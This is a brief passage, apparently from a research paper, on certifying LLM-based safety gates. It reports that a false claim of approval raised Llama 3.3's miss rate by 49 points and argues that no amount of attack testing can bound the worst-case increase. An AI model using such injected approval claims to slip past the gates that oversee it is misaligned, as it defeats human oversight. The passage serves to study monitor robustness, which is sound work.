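The false claim of approval raised Llama 3.3's miss rate by 49 percentage points at a fixed cut-off. If an attack could do the same to a gate whose miss rate was certified to be at most 10%, that limit would rise to 59%. To keep the limit at 10%, the owner would have to prove that no attack can raise the miss rate by as much as 10 points, then certify the gate on ordinary violations to a limit low enough that adding the largest possible increase still gives no more than 10%. Testing any number of attacks can't establish the largest possible increase, because the next attacker may find a stronger attack.
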